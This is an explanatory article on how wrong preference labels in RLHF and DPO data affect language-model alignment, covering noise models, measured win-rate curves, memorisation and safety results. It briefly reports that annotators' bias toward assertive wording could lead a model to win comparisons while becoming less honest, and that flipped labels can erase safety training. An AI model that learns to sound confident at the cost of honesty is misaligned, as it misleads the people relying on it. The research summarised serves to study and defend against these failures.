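# How wrong preference labels affect a language model's alignment and its benchmark scores

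## What is preference-label noise, and which scores could it change?

Preference-label noise means wrong labels in the comparison data that developers use to align a language model. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then usually learns from examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then learns from comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator, who may be a person or another model, reads a prompt with two responses and labels the one that seems better "chosen" and the other "rejected". The prompt and its two labelled responses form a preference pair. A flip is a swap of the two labels, so that the worse response is labelled "chosen". The noise rate, ε, is the share of pairs whose label is wrong.

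HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with about 161,000 training pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, contains a clear example of a wrong preference label. A user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other recommendations. One response praises board games and offers to design one for the couple. The other suggests dancing, going to the beach, hiking or cooking together. The original annotator chose the first. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) relabelled a sample of the dataset in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and count this label as a plain mistake.

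### From one pair to a trained model

Two routes lead from the board-game pair to a trained model, and both start from the same statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that it gives each response a hidden score for quality and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the gap between the two scores:

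$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the first and second response, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between them into a probability. Annotators pick each response half the time if the scores are equal, and pick the higher-scoring one 88% of the time if the scores differ by 2.

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network that scores responses, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, where r is the score, x the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. On the board-game pair, this raises the score of the irrelevant answer and lowers that of the useful one. The language model then writes its own responses, and the reward model scores them. Training raises the average score minus a penalty, weighted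 by β, for drifting from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. A wrong label affects the language model only through these scores, but it can distort the score of any response that resembles those in the mislabelled pair.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution, in which the reward of a response y equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. (π is the probability that the model gives to a response, π_ref the probability under the reference model.) The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

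$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(m)], \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The margin m is the chosen response's gain in log-probability from training, relative to the reference model, minus the rejected response's gain, with the difference scaled by β. A positive margin means that training has shifted the model toward the labeled preference.

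Flipping a label turns m into −m. The gradient weights each pair by σ(−m), which is close to 0 when the model already agrees with the label and close to 1 when it strongly disagrees. This weighting is sensible if the labels are right. On a flipped pair, however, the weight grows as the model gets better at telling good responses from bad ones, so wrong labels push the model away from the correct preferences most strongly when it has already learned them.

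Across many similar pairs, the effects of correct and wrong labels partly cancel. If a share ε of the labels are wrong, the average loss is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − ε, which gives a margin m of 1.39 at 20% noise, 0.41 at 40% and zero at 50%. Scattered errors therefore weaken the learned preference, but reversing it takes a majority of wrong labels. In the extreme case, a bug flips every label or the sign of the whole reward, and the preference is completely reversed.

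### Four models of how labels go wrong

Experimenters simulate annotators' errors so that they can control the error rate. The simplest simulation is uniform noise, which flips each pair's label with the same probability ε. It represents lapses of attention and other random errors. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, base their theory on this model and a second one, in which flips are more likely when the two responses are closer in quality.

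*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) also uses the second model. Its simulated annotator prefers the better response with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference in true reward between the two responses and γ sets how random the annotator's choices are. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with competing summaries, γ = 0.9 gives an overall noise rate of 20%. At that setting, the annotator chooses at random between equally good responses and picks the worse one about 10% of the time when their rewards differ by two points.

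With γ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. On the reward scale of Gao and colleagues, an annotator who followed Bradley-Terry exactly would have a "noise rate" a little above 20% on TL;DR and a little under 30% on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. DPO's loss already allows for some of what researchers count as noise.

A third kind of noise comes from an imperfect reward model. Many developers use a model to label the pairs, and Gao and colleagues simulate its errors by adding random Gaussian error to each response's true score before comparing the two. Small errors can reverse small gaps between scores, so these wrong labels are also more common on pairs with close scores.

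In the most general model, the probability that a label is wrong depends on the content of the pair. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) write this probability as a function ρ(x) of the text in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features such as the margin. Uniform noise is the special case in which ρ is constant. Concentrated corruption is the opposite extreme, in which the flips fall mostly on one kind of pair. The overall noise rate ε doesn't distinguish between the two. If harmlessness pairs make up a quarter of a dataset, an ε of 10% could mean that 10% of the labels are wrong for every kind of pair, or that 40% of the harmlessness labels are wrong and all the others are right.

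### How many labels are wrong to begin with?

Real datasets contain doubtful labels even before researchers deliberately flip any. Baseline disagreement is the share of labels in an ordinary dataset that a second, trusted judge would reverse. Gao and colleagues collected published figures of 19 to 37% for human labels on MT-Bench (a set of 80 two-turn questions for chat assistants), 15 to about 41% for AI judges across several datasets, and 21 to 37% for reward models.

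The human figure of 19 to 37% measures how often experts disagree with one another, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the share of crowd workers' preferences that are noisy. It comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 voters, mostly graduate students whom the paper treats as experts, compared model answers. Two voters agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% when ties counted, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. The higher rate includes cases in which only one voter called a tie, which flipping a label cannot reproduce. Even the 19% overstates individual error. If each question had a right answer and two voters erred independently at the same rate, an error rate of about 11% each would produce 19% disagreement.

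Later studies estimated label noise by comparing the original labels with new human labels or a model's predictions. Yeh and colleagues had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the human labels and counted the pairs on which its predictions contradicted them. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

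| Labels | Judge | Share in dispute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, expert votes | a second expert | 19% without ties | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* |
| HH-RLHF, 160 pairs | majority of three researchers | 25% reversed, another 25% "both are bad" | Yeh and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | reward model trained on the same labels | 25% | Xu and colleagues |
| TL;DR | reward model trained on the same labels | 20% | Xu and colleagues |
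| HH-RLHF | Cleanlab | 39% | Pan and colleagues |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | Cleanlab | 48% | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | Cleanlab | 6% | Pan and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety labels) | Cleanlab | 1% | Pan and colleagues |

The 39% figure for HH-RLHF probably overestimates the share of flipped labels. Pan and colleagues report 321,600 samples, twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that the tool judged each response on its own as good or bad. Such a check would flag a poor response even if it was rightly chosen over a worse one. The two checks that compared whole pairs in HH-RLHF both gave 25%.

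Even when a careful judge reverses a preference label, the original may not have been wrong. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, says that no ground truth exists for whether a label is correct. Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs on which their own annotators disagreed and attributed 37% to differing thresholds, 29% to differing criteria, 28% to subjective questions and only 2% to mislabelling. Preferences can also depend on how annotators are asked for them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that about 60% of feedback could yield contradictory preferences depending on whether annotators rated responses singly or ranked them against each other.

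Stronger judges still disagree about which response is better. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro ranked four responses per prompt with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.48, so they ordered about a quarter of the pairs in opposite ways. But when GPT-4.1 ranked a biased response first and an unbiased one last, Gemini agreed 99.8% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be over responses that are close in quality.

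There is nonetheless good evidence that many disputed labels are real mistakes. Xu and colleagues flipped every label that their reward model contradicted, then compared DPO training on the original and flipped data. Flipping raised the share of prompts on which an AI judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a similar gain for reward models after flipping the labels of pairs with the lowest preference strength, where the bottom 20% had hurt performance. Flipping labels in bulk must also reverse some correct ones, so these results show only that it fixed more labels than it spoiled.

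Human errors may also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied annotators who rated the same or similar material more than once. One annotator gave two descriptions of the same nuclear reactor sabotage harm scores of 100 and 0. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, whereas uniform noise favours neither side.

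The ratings are of single prompts, not pairs of responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such annotators gives a better reward model. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the pattern.

Baseline disagreement complicates every experiment that adds flips to an existing dataset. If a share b of the labels is already wrong and the experimenter flips a random share ε, the true noise rate becomes b + ε − 2bε. With b at 25%, flipping 20% of the labels gives a true noise rate of 35%. Gao and colleagues avoid this by sampling new pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model and letting a large reward model decide which response in each pair is better. Their noise rates therefore start from zero, as judged by that reward model. Loss functions that correct for a known noise rate have the same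 problem, because they must be given the total rate, including the errors already in the dataset.

### Four kinds of score

A study's findings about label noise depend a good deal on how it evaluates the trained model. The most common measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Gao and colleagues compare the trained model with its starting point, so 50% means no gain. Flipped labels should affect win rates, because the judge answers the same sort of question as the annotators. For the same reason, errors that the judge and annotators share may not show up in win rates. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that preference scores give too little weight to factual accuracy and that assertive wording distorts how many factual errors annotators perceive. A model that learned to sound certain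 could therefore win more comparisons while becoming less honest.

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that a model ranks as their labels do. It is easy to compute and suits theoretical work, and Im and Li prove their results about it. But a model may rank two given responses correctly without writing better ones. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, labels from GPT-4o led to similar preference accuracies on HH-RLHF and TL;DR (74.7% and 78.8%), while DPO on those labels gave win rates of 49.2% and 59.2%. The test labels also need to be correct, because if a quarter of them are wrong, a model that ranks every pair correctly scores 75%.

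Tests of harmlessness and honesty check for specific failures. Pan and colleagues, for instance, gave their trained models 2,000 adversarial requests from the HarmBench test suite and had another model judge whether each response was safe. Such a test can detect damage that an average over ordinary prompts would hide, especially if the flipped labels are on harmlessness pairs.

Capability benchmarks test knowledge or skill with questions that have checkable answers. MMLU has multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects, and GSM8K has school-level arithmetic problems. Wrong preference labels should change these scores less, because a pair about ideas for a date carries no information about algebra and the β term keeps the model near its reference. The MT-Bench paper gives an indirect example from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference labels. Training the 7-billion-parameter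 LLaMA model on about 3,000 conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its MMLU score rose from 35.2 to 37.3. This suggests that judged quality can rise much more than stored knowledge, though it does not establish what flipped labels do.

TruthfulQA falls between the last two kinds. The MT-Bench paper lists it beside MMLU as a standardized benchmark because its multiple-choice version has fixed answers, but many alignment studies count it as a test of honesty because its questions invite common misconceptions. A wrong answer may come from ignorance or from repeating what people tend to say. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. In the LLaMA example, the TruthfulQA score rose from 0.22 to 0.32, a much larger relative gain than on MMLU, which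 looks more like a change in how the model answers than a gain in knowledge. If a model's TruthfulQA score falls after training on flipped labels, its MMLU score is the first thing to check, because lost knowledge is a less likely explanation if MMLU has held steady.

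## How quickly does alignment fall as more labels are flipped?

Uniform noise reverses a preference only when most labels are wrong, so alignment should fall slowly when few labels are flipped and steeply as the noise rate nears 50%. Experiments with short training runs mostly support this. With longer training, alignment can fall quickly even when few labels are flipped, because a model that sees the same pairs repeatedly may memorize individual wrong labels.

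### Why the first flips cost little

Suppose that annotators who make no slips would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that uniform noise then flips a share ε of their labels. A ends up as "chosen" if an annotator preferred it and the label survived, or if an annotator preferred B and the noise swapped the labels. The observed probability is

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

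Subtracting one half from each side gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so noise multiplies the better response's lead by 1 − 2ε. If p is 0.9, A appears to win 74% of the time when 20% of labels are flipped and 58% when 40% are flipped.

This shrinkage also occurs in DPO. When training begins, the model is identical to its reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same gradient weight, σ(0) = ½. A fraction p̃ of the labels push the model toward A and the rest push it toward B, so the average push toward A is ½p̃ − ½(1 − p̃) = p̃ − ½. In the example, this push falls from 0.40 with clean labels to 0.24 when 20% are flipped and 0.08 when 40% are flipped.

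Flipped labels also lower the margin that DPO trains toward. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the margin at which DPO's average loss is lowest, which is log(p/(1 − p)) on clean labels and log(p̃/(1 − p̃)) on noisy ones, where p and p̃ are the probabilities that a clean label and a noisy label favour A. For p = 0.9, this margin is 2.20 without flips, 1.05 with 20% of labels flipped and 0.32 with 40% flipped, so the model still favours A, but less strongly.

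Flipped labels similarly shrink the gap between the rewards a reward model gives to the two responses in a pair. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. The average gap halved at 16% flipped labels for DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and at 33% for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Pairwise accuracy did not track this decline. The formula predicts halving at 19% for pairs with p = 0.9 and at 25% for nearly even pairs, so the gap shrank about as expected for the smaller model and more slowly for the larger one. The rewards also became more dependent on response length.

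A weaker signal takes more data to detect. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely observations pin down an unknown quantity, gives the exchange rate. Compared with a clean label, a noisy one carries this share of the information about p:

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \times \frac{p(1-p)}{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}$$

For two responses of nearly equal quality, the fraction on the right is close to 1, so about (1 − 2ε)² of the information remains, which is 36% at 20% flips and 4% at 40%. To learn the preference as well as from clean labels, a developer would need almost three times as many pairs at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. Clear-cut pairs lose more information, because their clean labels are nearly unanimous and flips make the two responses look closer in quality. With p = 0.9, only 17% of the information remains at 20% flips and 1.5% at 40%.

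| Noise rate | Factor 1 − 2ε | A's observed share, p = 0.9 | Information left, near-even pair | Information left, p = 0.9 | Majority of 25 labels is right, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 90% | 100% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 82% | 64% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 74% | 36% | 17% | 99.5% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 66% | 16% | 6% | 95% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 58% | 4% | 1.5% | 79% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

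The factor 1 − 2ε and the reliability of a single label both fall in a straight line as more labels are flipped. The last column curves because of averaging. If 25 independent labels bear on the same choice and the majority decides, the first 20 percentage points of noise lower accuracy by half a point, and the last ten lower it by 29 points. A language model averages more loosely, because its prompts differ, but it gets the same kind of protection when it learns one rule from many similar pairs. Accuracy should therefore fall slowly over a wider range of noise when many pairs support a rule, and may fall quickly from the start when only a handful do.

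### The measured curve

In April 2024, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of noise rates up to 50% on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering requests from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a Google language model with 770 million parameters, for each task, then sampled eight responses to every prompt and grouped them at random into four pairs. They used a reward model with 11 billion parameters to supply the correct labels, and simulated three annotators who each made a different kind of error: uniform flips, errors on close pairs, or Gaussian error. They used the same reward model to measure win rates, and repeated each run five to ten times with different random seeds.

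When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The paper's abstract reports a 30-point loss from a 10-point rise in wrong labels, but that figure applies only above 40%.

Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%. With completely random labels, the win rate fell below 50%, so DPO left the model worse than before training. This is probably because DPO still fits chance patterns in a finite sample, and arbitrary changes to a fine-tuned model tend to harm its responses.

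At any given noise rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm, even though errors on close pairs ought to matter less. A likely explanation is that the simulated annotators become more alike as the noise rises. To reach 40% noise on the Reddit task, the annotator whose errors depend on the gap in quality has to be set to γ = 3.9. It then picks the worse response 37% of the time even when the rewards differ by two points, which is close to flipping every label with the same probability. None of the three annotators made errors on only one kind of pair, such as pairs about harmlessness.

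Gao and colleagues also tested common remedies. Raising β, which keeps the model closer to the reference model, generally did not help and sometimes made results on the Reddit task worse. Raising the dropout rate, the share of the network's units that training switches off at random, did significant harm. Both measures limit what the model learns from correct and wrong labels alike, so neither increases the proportion it learns from correct ones.

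Discarding doubtful pairs helped against some kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues computed a confidence for each pair, σ(gap), from the gap between the reward model's scores, and kept only the pairs above a threshold. When the wrong labels came from close calls or Gaussian error, a threshold of 0.8 raised the win rate significantly on both tasks and at every noise rate, even though it removed more than half of the data. It did not help against uniform flips. The filter used the size of the gap and ignored which response the label favoured, so it removed correct and flipped labels in equal proportion and the noise rate stayed the same. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data, and performance fell under every kind of noise.

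A developer couldn't copy the successful filter exactly, because its confidence estimates came from the same reward model that defined the right answers. Anyone with access to such a model could relabel the data instead. Still, when errors are concentrated in pairs whose responses are close in quality, discarding half of the pairs to get cleaner labels can be worthwhile.

These experiments are old for this field, and T5-Large is tiny compared with current models. The experiments measured the quality of summaries and the helpfulness of replies, but did not test harmlessness or honesty.

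Later experiments used somewhat larger models and more familiar datasets. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs (passes over the data). A separate reward model compared its responses with those of a model trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the flips did no damage. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports one-epoch runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in which GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was more helpful than a reference response.

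| Plain DPO training | Opponent | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback, two epochs | DPO on unflipped labels | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF, one epoch | reference response | 84.5 | – | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback, one epoch | reference response | 60.3 | – | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |

The Qwen curve steepens as expected, losing about four points at each of the first two steps and seven at the third. The Llama curves are much flatter and lose only about five points in all. The Llama model had already gone through Meta's instruction tuning and then supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so it may have beaten many of the reference responses before DPO began, which may partly explain the flatter curves. How much the five-point loss matters depends on how much DPO had added, since it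 would be a small part of a 30-point gain but most of a six-point one.

The flat curve on HH-RLHF is particularly hard to take at face value. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, flipping 40% of all labels brings the true noise rate to 45%, well into the steep part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found. A fall of only five points at that noise rate suggests that DPO had improved this score little even without the added flips, or that many of the disputed labels in HH-RLHF are not wrong.

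Other scores also fall. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), 20% noise lowered standard DPO's MT-Bench score from 8.15 to 7.68 out of 10. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that preference accuracy dropped from 63.6% to 55.2% at 40% flips. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) tested several variants of DPO at 5 to 30% flips, with the training recipe that Luo and colleagues also used. Between 20% and 30%, the win rate against clean-label DPO fell from 43.8% to 31.3% for γ-PO and from 43.1% to 33.8% for Dr. DPO. Both variants had lost less between 10% and 20%, which is consistent with a decline that steepens as more labels are flipped. But these were single runs on 80 prompts, where chance can easily move a win rate by five points.

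### When theory promises near-zero error

Im and Li proved a theorem about how far the slow part of the curve can extend. They treat the model's final internal representation of each prompt as a point. The points cluster around two directions, depending on which of two opposite answers is right. If the clusters are tight and well separated, and there are enough training pairs, a model trained for a limited number of steps misranks almost no new pairs until the noise rate gets close to one half.

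How close depends on the number of pairs, N, and on the tightness of the clusters, which can be written as g. A lemma in the proof allows noise up to

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - \frac{3(2+g)}{2g}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

With g = 1, the noise limit is about 13% for 1,000 pairs, 36% for 10,000 and 45% for 100,000. These are guarantees under the theorem's assumptions, so a model may tolerate more noise than this. For loose or poorly separated clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(g²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic terms. The factor (1 − 2ε)² also appears in the information calculation, and it means that going from 20% to 40% noise multiplies the data requirement by nine. Near ε = ½, the model is no longer protected from the noise, and the error rises almost linearly toward one half.

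The proof also requires training to stop while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. Im and Li chose this condition because developers usually fine-tune for few steps to avoid overfitting. The flips must also be independent. Im and Li expect the result to extend to flip probabilities that vary from pair to pair, with the average rate replacing ε, but they expect larger errors if the wrong labels are arranged in the worst possible way.

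Im and Li checked whether real representations look like this by examining those of Llama-3.1-8B on statements that Anthropic had written to test for particular traits. The representations were almost equal in length, and on average each had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the mean of its group, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. In simulations with artificial data, accuracy stayed flat up to higher noise rates when the clusters were tighter and the samples larger, as the theorem predicts.

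Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B itself on two of the traits: a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that cannot communicate. They chose these data over HH-RLHF because far fewer of the labels are wrong to begin with. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points, trained all of the model's weights for two epochs with DPO or one of two related losses, and averaged the results of ten runs at each setting.

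The average representations of the two sides were 18.3 apart for the acausal-trade statements and 5.1 apart for the statements about safety precautions. Accuracy on held-out acausal-trade statements stayed high up to a larger noise rate, while accuracy on the safety statements began a nearly straight decline at a lower one. The safety-related trait was therefore more fragile, but two traits are too few to generalize about safety data.

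Separation also depends on the model. On the safety statements it was 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. On both traits, flipped labels affected the instruction-tuned model least and the smallest model most, though further increases in separation helped less once it was already large. If this ordering holds more widely, current models should tolerate more noise than T5-Large did.

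However, the test is much easier than ordinary alignment. Im and Li scored only whether the model correctly ranked short, opposite answers to a statement. In HH-RLHF, the two responses may be long, differ in several ways at once and be almost equally good, which leaves far less separation between them. The theorem explains how a model can tolerate 40% noise in favourable conditions, but it doesn't show that 40% is safe for a real dataset.

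### When the model memorises wrong labels

Alignment holds up despite some wrong labels only if the model treats similar pairs alike, so that the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. But a large network can tell pairs apart by their exact wording and fit each label separately, in which case the correct labels no longer offset the wrong ones.

DPO's gradient encourages the model to fit mislabelled pairs individually. When 20% of labels are flipped and the model gives every pair the same margin, the loss is lowest at the margin where each correctly labelled pair has a gradient weight of 0.2 and each flipped pair a weight of 0.8. The flipped pairs then supply half of the total push, which cancels the other half as long as the model treats all pairs alike. The training loss can fall further only if the model learns to distinguish the mislabelled pairs from similar, correctly labelled ones.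 *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise concludes from the form of the loss that DPO is prone to overfit mislabelled pairs, and that an overfitted model is liable to make large updates on ambiguous ones.

For *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, researchers trained a small network to tell which of two images showed the larger handwritten digit. They used 10,000 pairs, 100 epochs and the same logistic loss as DPO. Accuracy on new pairs was 89.8% with no flipped labels, and fell to 80.8%, 73.9%, 66.2% and 58.3% at noise rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

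In those figures, accuracy falls at a steady rate, almost exactly along the straight line for single labels. With p = 0.898, the formula ε + (1 − 2ε)p gives 81.8%, 73.9%, 65.9% and 58.0%. After 100 epochs, the network was about as reliable as one noisy label, although the data still held enough information for a much better result. A ramp loss, which stops responding to pairs whose labels strongly disagree with the network's predictions, gave an accuracy of 86.8% at 20% flips and 70.8% at 40%.

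Developers don't normally train on preference pairs for 100 epochs, but performance can drop much earlier. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with plain DPO. A second epoch lowered its accuracy on held-out pairs from 71.2% to 68.4%, and its score on RewardBench, a test of how well models rank responses, from 75.5 to 73.3. They flipped no labels, so the drops show overfitting in general and can't be attributed to wrong labels. Response quality didn't always fall with ranking accuracy. They also trained three DPO variants for a second epoch, and all three ranked pairs less accurately afterwards, but two had higher win rates.

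Other evidence is mixed too. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO did worse when trained on the full training set than on 100,000 samples. The paper suggests overfitting as a possible cause but does not test this. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a second epoch seems to have helped. The methods without pair-by-pair correction had win rates of about 30% after one epoch, whereas plain DPO reached 34.5% after two, even with 30% of labels flipped. They trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), which may have limited how much the model could memorise. How many epochs it takes for memorisation to outweigh further learning evidently depends on the setup.

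Stopping training early is the obvious precaution, but it works best if networks learn the general pattern before the exceptions, which isn't guaranteed. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that models trained on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers memorised the wrong answers faster than they fitted the right ones during the first epochs. The effect appeared with three optimisers. Those models processed the whole dataset at every step, while language models usually train on small batches, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

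It is also hard to know when to stop training. Developers usually rely on the loss on held-out pairs, but *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that it was misleading for DPO. Higher held-out loss went with better win rates, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have kept a worse model. Flipped labels make held-out loss even less reliable, because the held-out pairs contain the same kinds of errors unless someone has checked them. It would be better to generate responses at several points in training and have a trusted judge compare them, though this takes much more work than measuring the loss.

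According to *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's reward models memorised their training data so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass over it. The company therefore split training into two stages with different data. The first was a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which an ensemble of other reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 better comparisons and a lower learning rate.

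## Do harmlessness and honesty suffer more than helpfulness?

So far, when researchers have corrupted training in the same way and scored several qualities, helpfulness has usually fallen most and honesty least. However, flipped labels mainly remove what the model would have learned from correct ones, and preference training contributes a different amount to each quality. It can supply most of a model's harmlessness, which can then drop sharply, but it may add very little honesty. A drop in a score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score before preference training.

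### How far harmlessness can fall

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, flipped up to 40% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of preference pairs about safety, and trained Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on the result with DPO and several variants. GPT-4.1-mini then judged the models' responses on test data without flips. DPO's win rate fell markedly as the share of flipped labels rose, although the paper gives the values only in a plot.

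With unflipped labels, DPO raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's win rate from 35.9% after supervised fine-tuning to 73.7%, and reduced the share of its responses that a specialised safety classifier judged unsafe from 68.7% to 11.3%. Pythia-2.8B's win rate rose only from 41.1% to 44.2%. If DPO started from the fine-tuned model, as it usually does, flipped labels could erase all of DPO's gains and lower Pythia's win rate by only about three points, while the same failure would lower LLaMA's by about 38.

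This makes the safety results hard to compare with earlier ones on helpfulness. The instruction-tuned Llama model that lost only about five points of helpfulness at 40% flips probably had less to gain from DPO. Yang and colleagues did not measure helpfulness on their own models, so their experiment shows that wrong labels damage harmlessness, but not whether they damage it more than helpfulness.

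They do offer a reason why harmlessness might be unusually fragile. They trained a simple classifier on the network's internal representations to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, then ranked neurons by how closely they matched the classifier's direction. Worst-case changes to fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the total increase in the alignment loss. If so few neurons carry safety behaviour, a modest number of wrong updates might undo it.

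That argument is incomplete because the evidence comes from changing the model's weights, not its labels, and there was no matching test for helpfulness. Protecting the critical neurons during ordinary DPO training also helped little. With unflipped labels, it lowered the average rate of unsafe responses on four unfamiliar safety benchmarks from 28.8% to 26.3%, but the rate on the familiar one rose slightly, from 26.6% to 27.3%. The version of the method that best withstood flipped labels used a reward model already trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so it did not have to learn safety from the flipped labels alone.

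### Safety after training on a noisy reward model

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models trained on labels to which they had added noise. They converted the harm-severity ratings in PKU-SafeRLHF into a yes-or-no label for each response, then trained a model on these clean labels and used its predictions to set a separate flip probability for each example. A flip changes the label of a single response rather than swapping the two responses in a pair.

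One reward model was trained on the uncorrected noisy labels, and another with the paper's correction, which uses a small clean sample to help estimate each label's chance of being wrong. Each was then used to train Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash judged whether the resulting models answered harmful requests safely. The correction raised the share of safe responses by 11 to 23 percentage points on three collections of adversarial prompts. On HarmBench, for example, the share rose from 66.5% to 79.4% for Qwen and from 52.2% to 69.6% for LLaMA.

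Gains of this size are good evidence that noise in a reward model can make the final language model less safe, but they don't measure how much damage the noise did. Pan and colleagues don't show a language model trained with a reward model that had seen only clean labels, so the correction may have recovered only part of the loss. Some of the improvement may also come from the correction's access to the 5% of labels that the experimenters had kept clean.

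The paper also applied the same noise procedure to helpfulness ratings in another dataset, HelpSteer, which allows a rough comparison. The correction reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.107 to 0.059 (45%) on helpfulness and from 0.086 to 0.049 (43%) on safety. These similar reductions give no sign that safety labels were more vulnerable than helpfulness labels.

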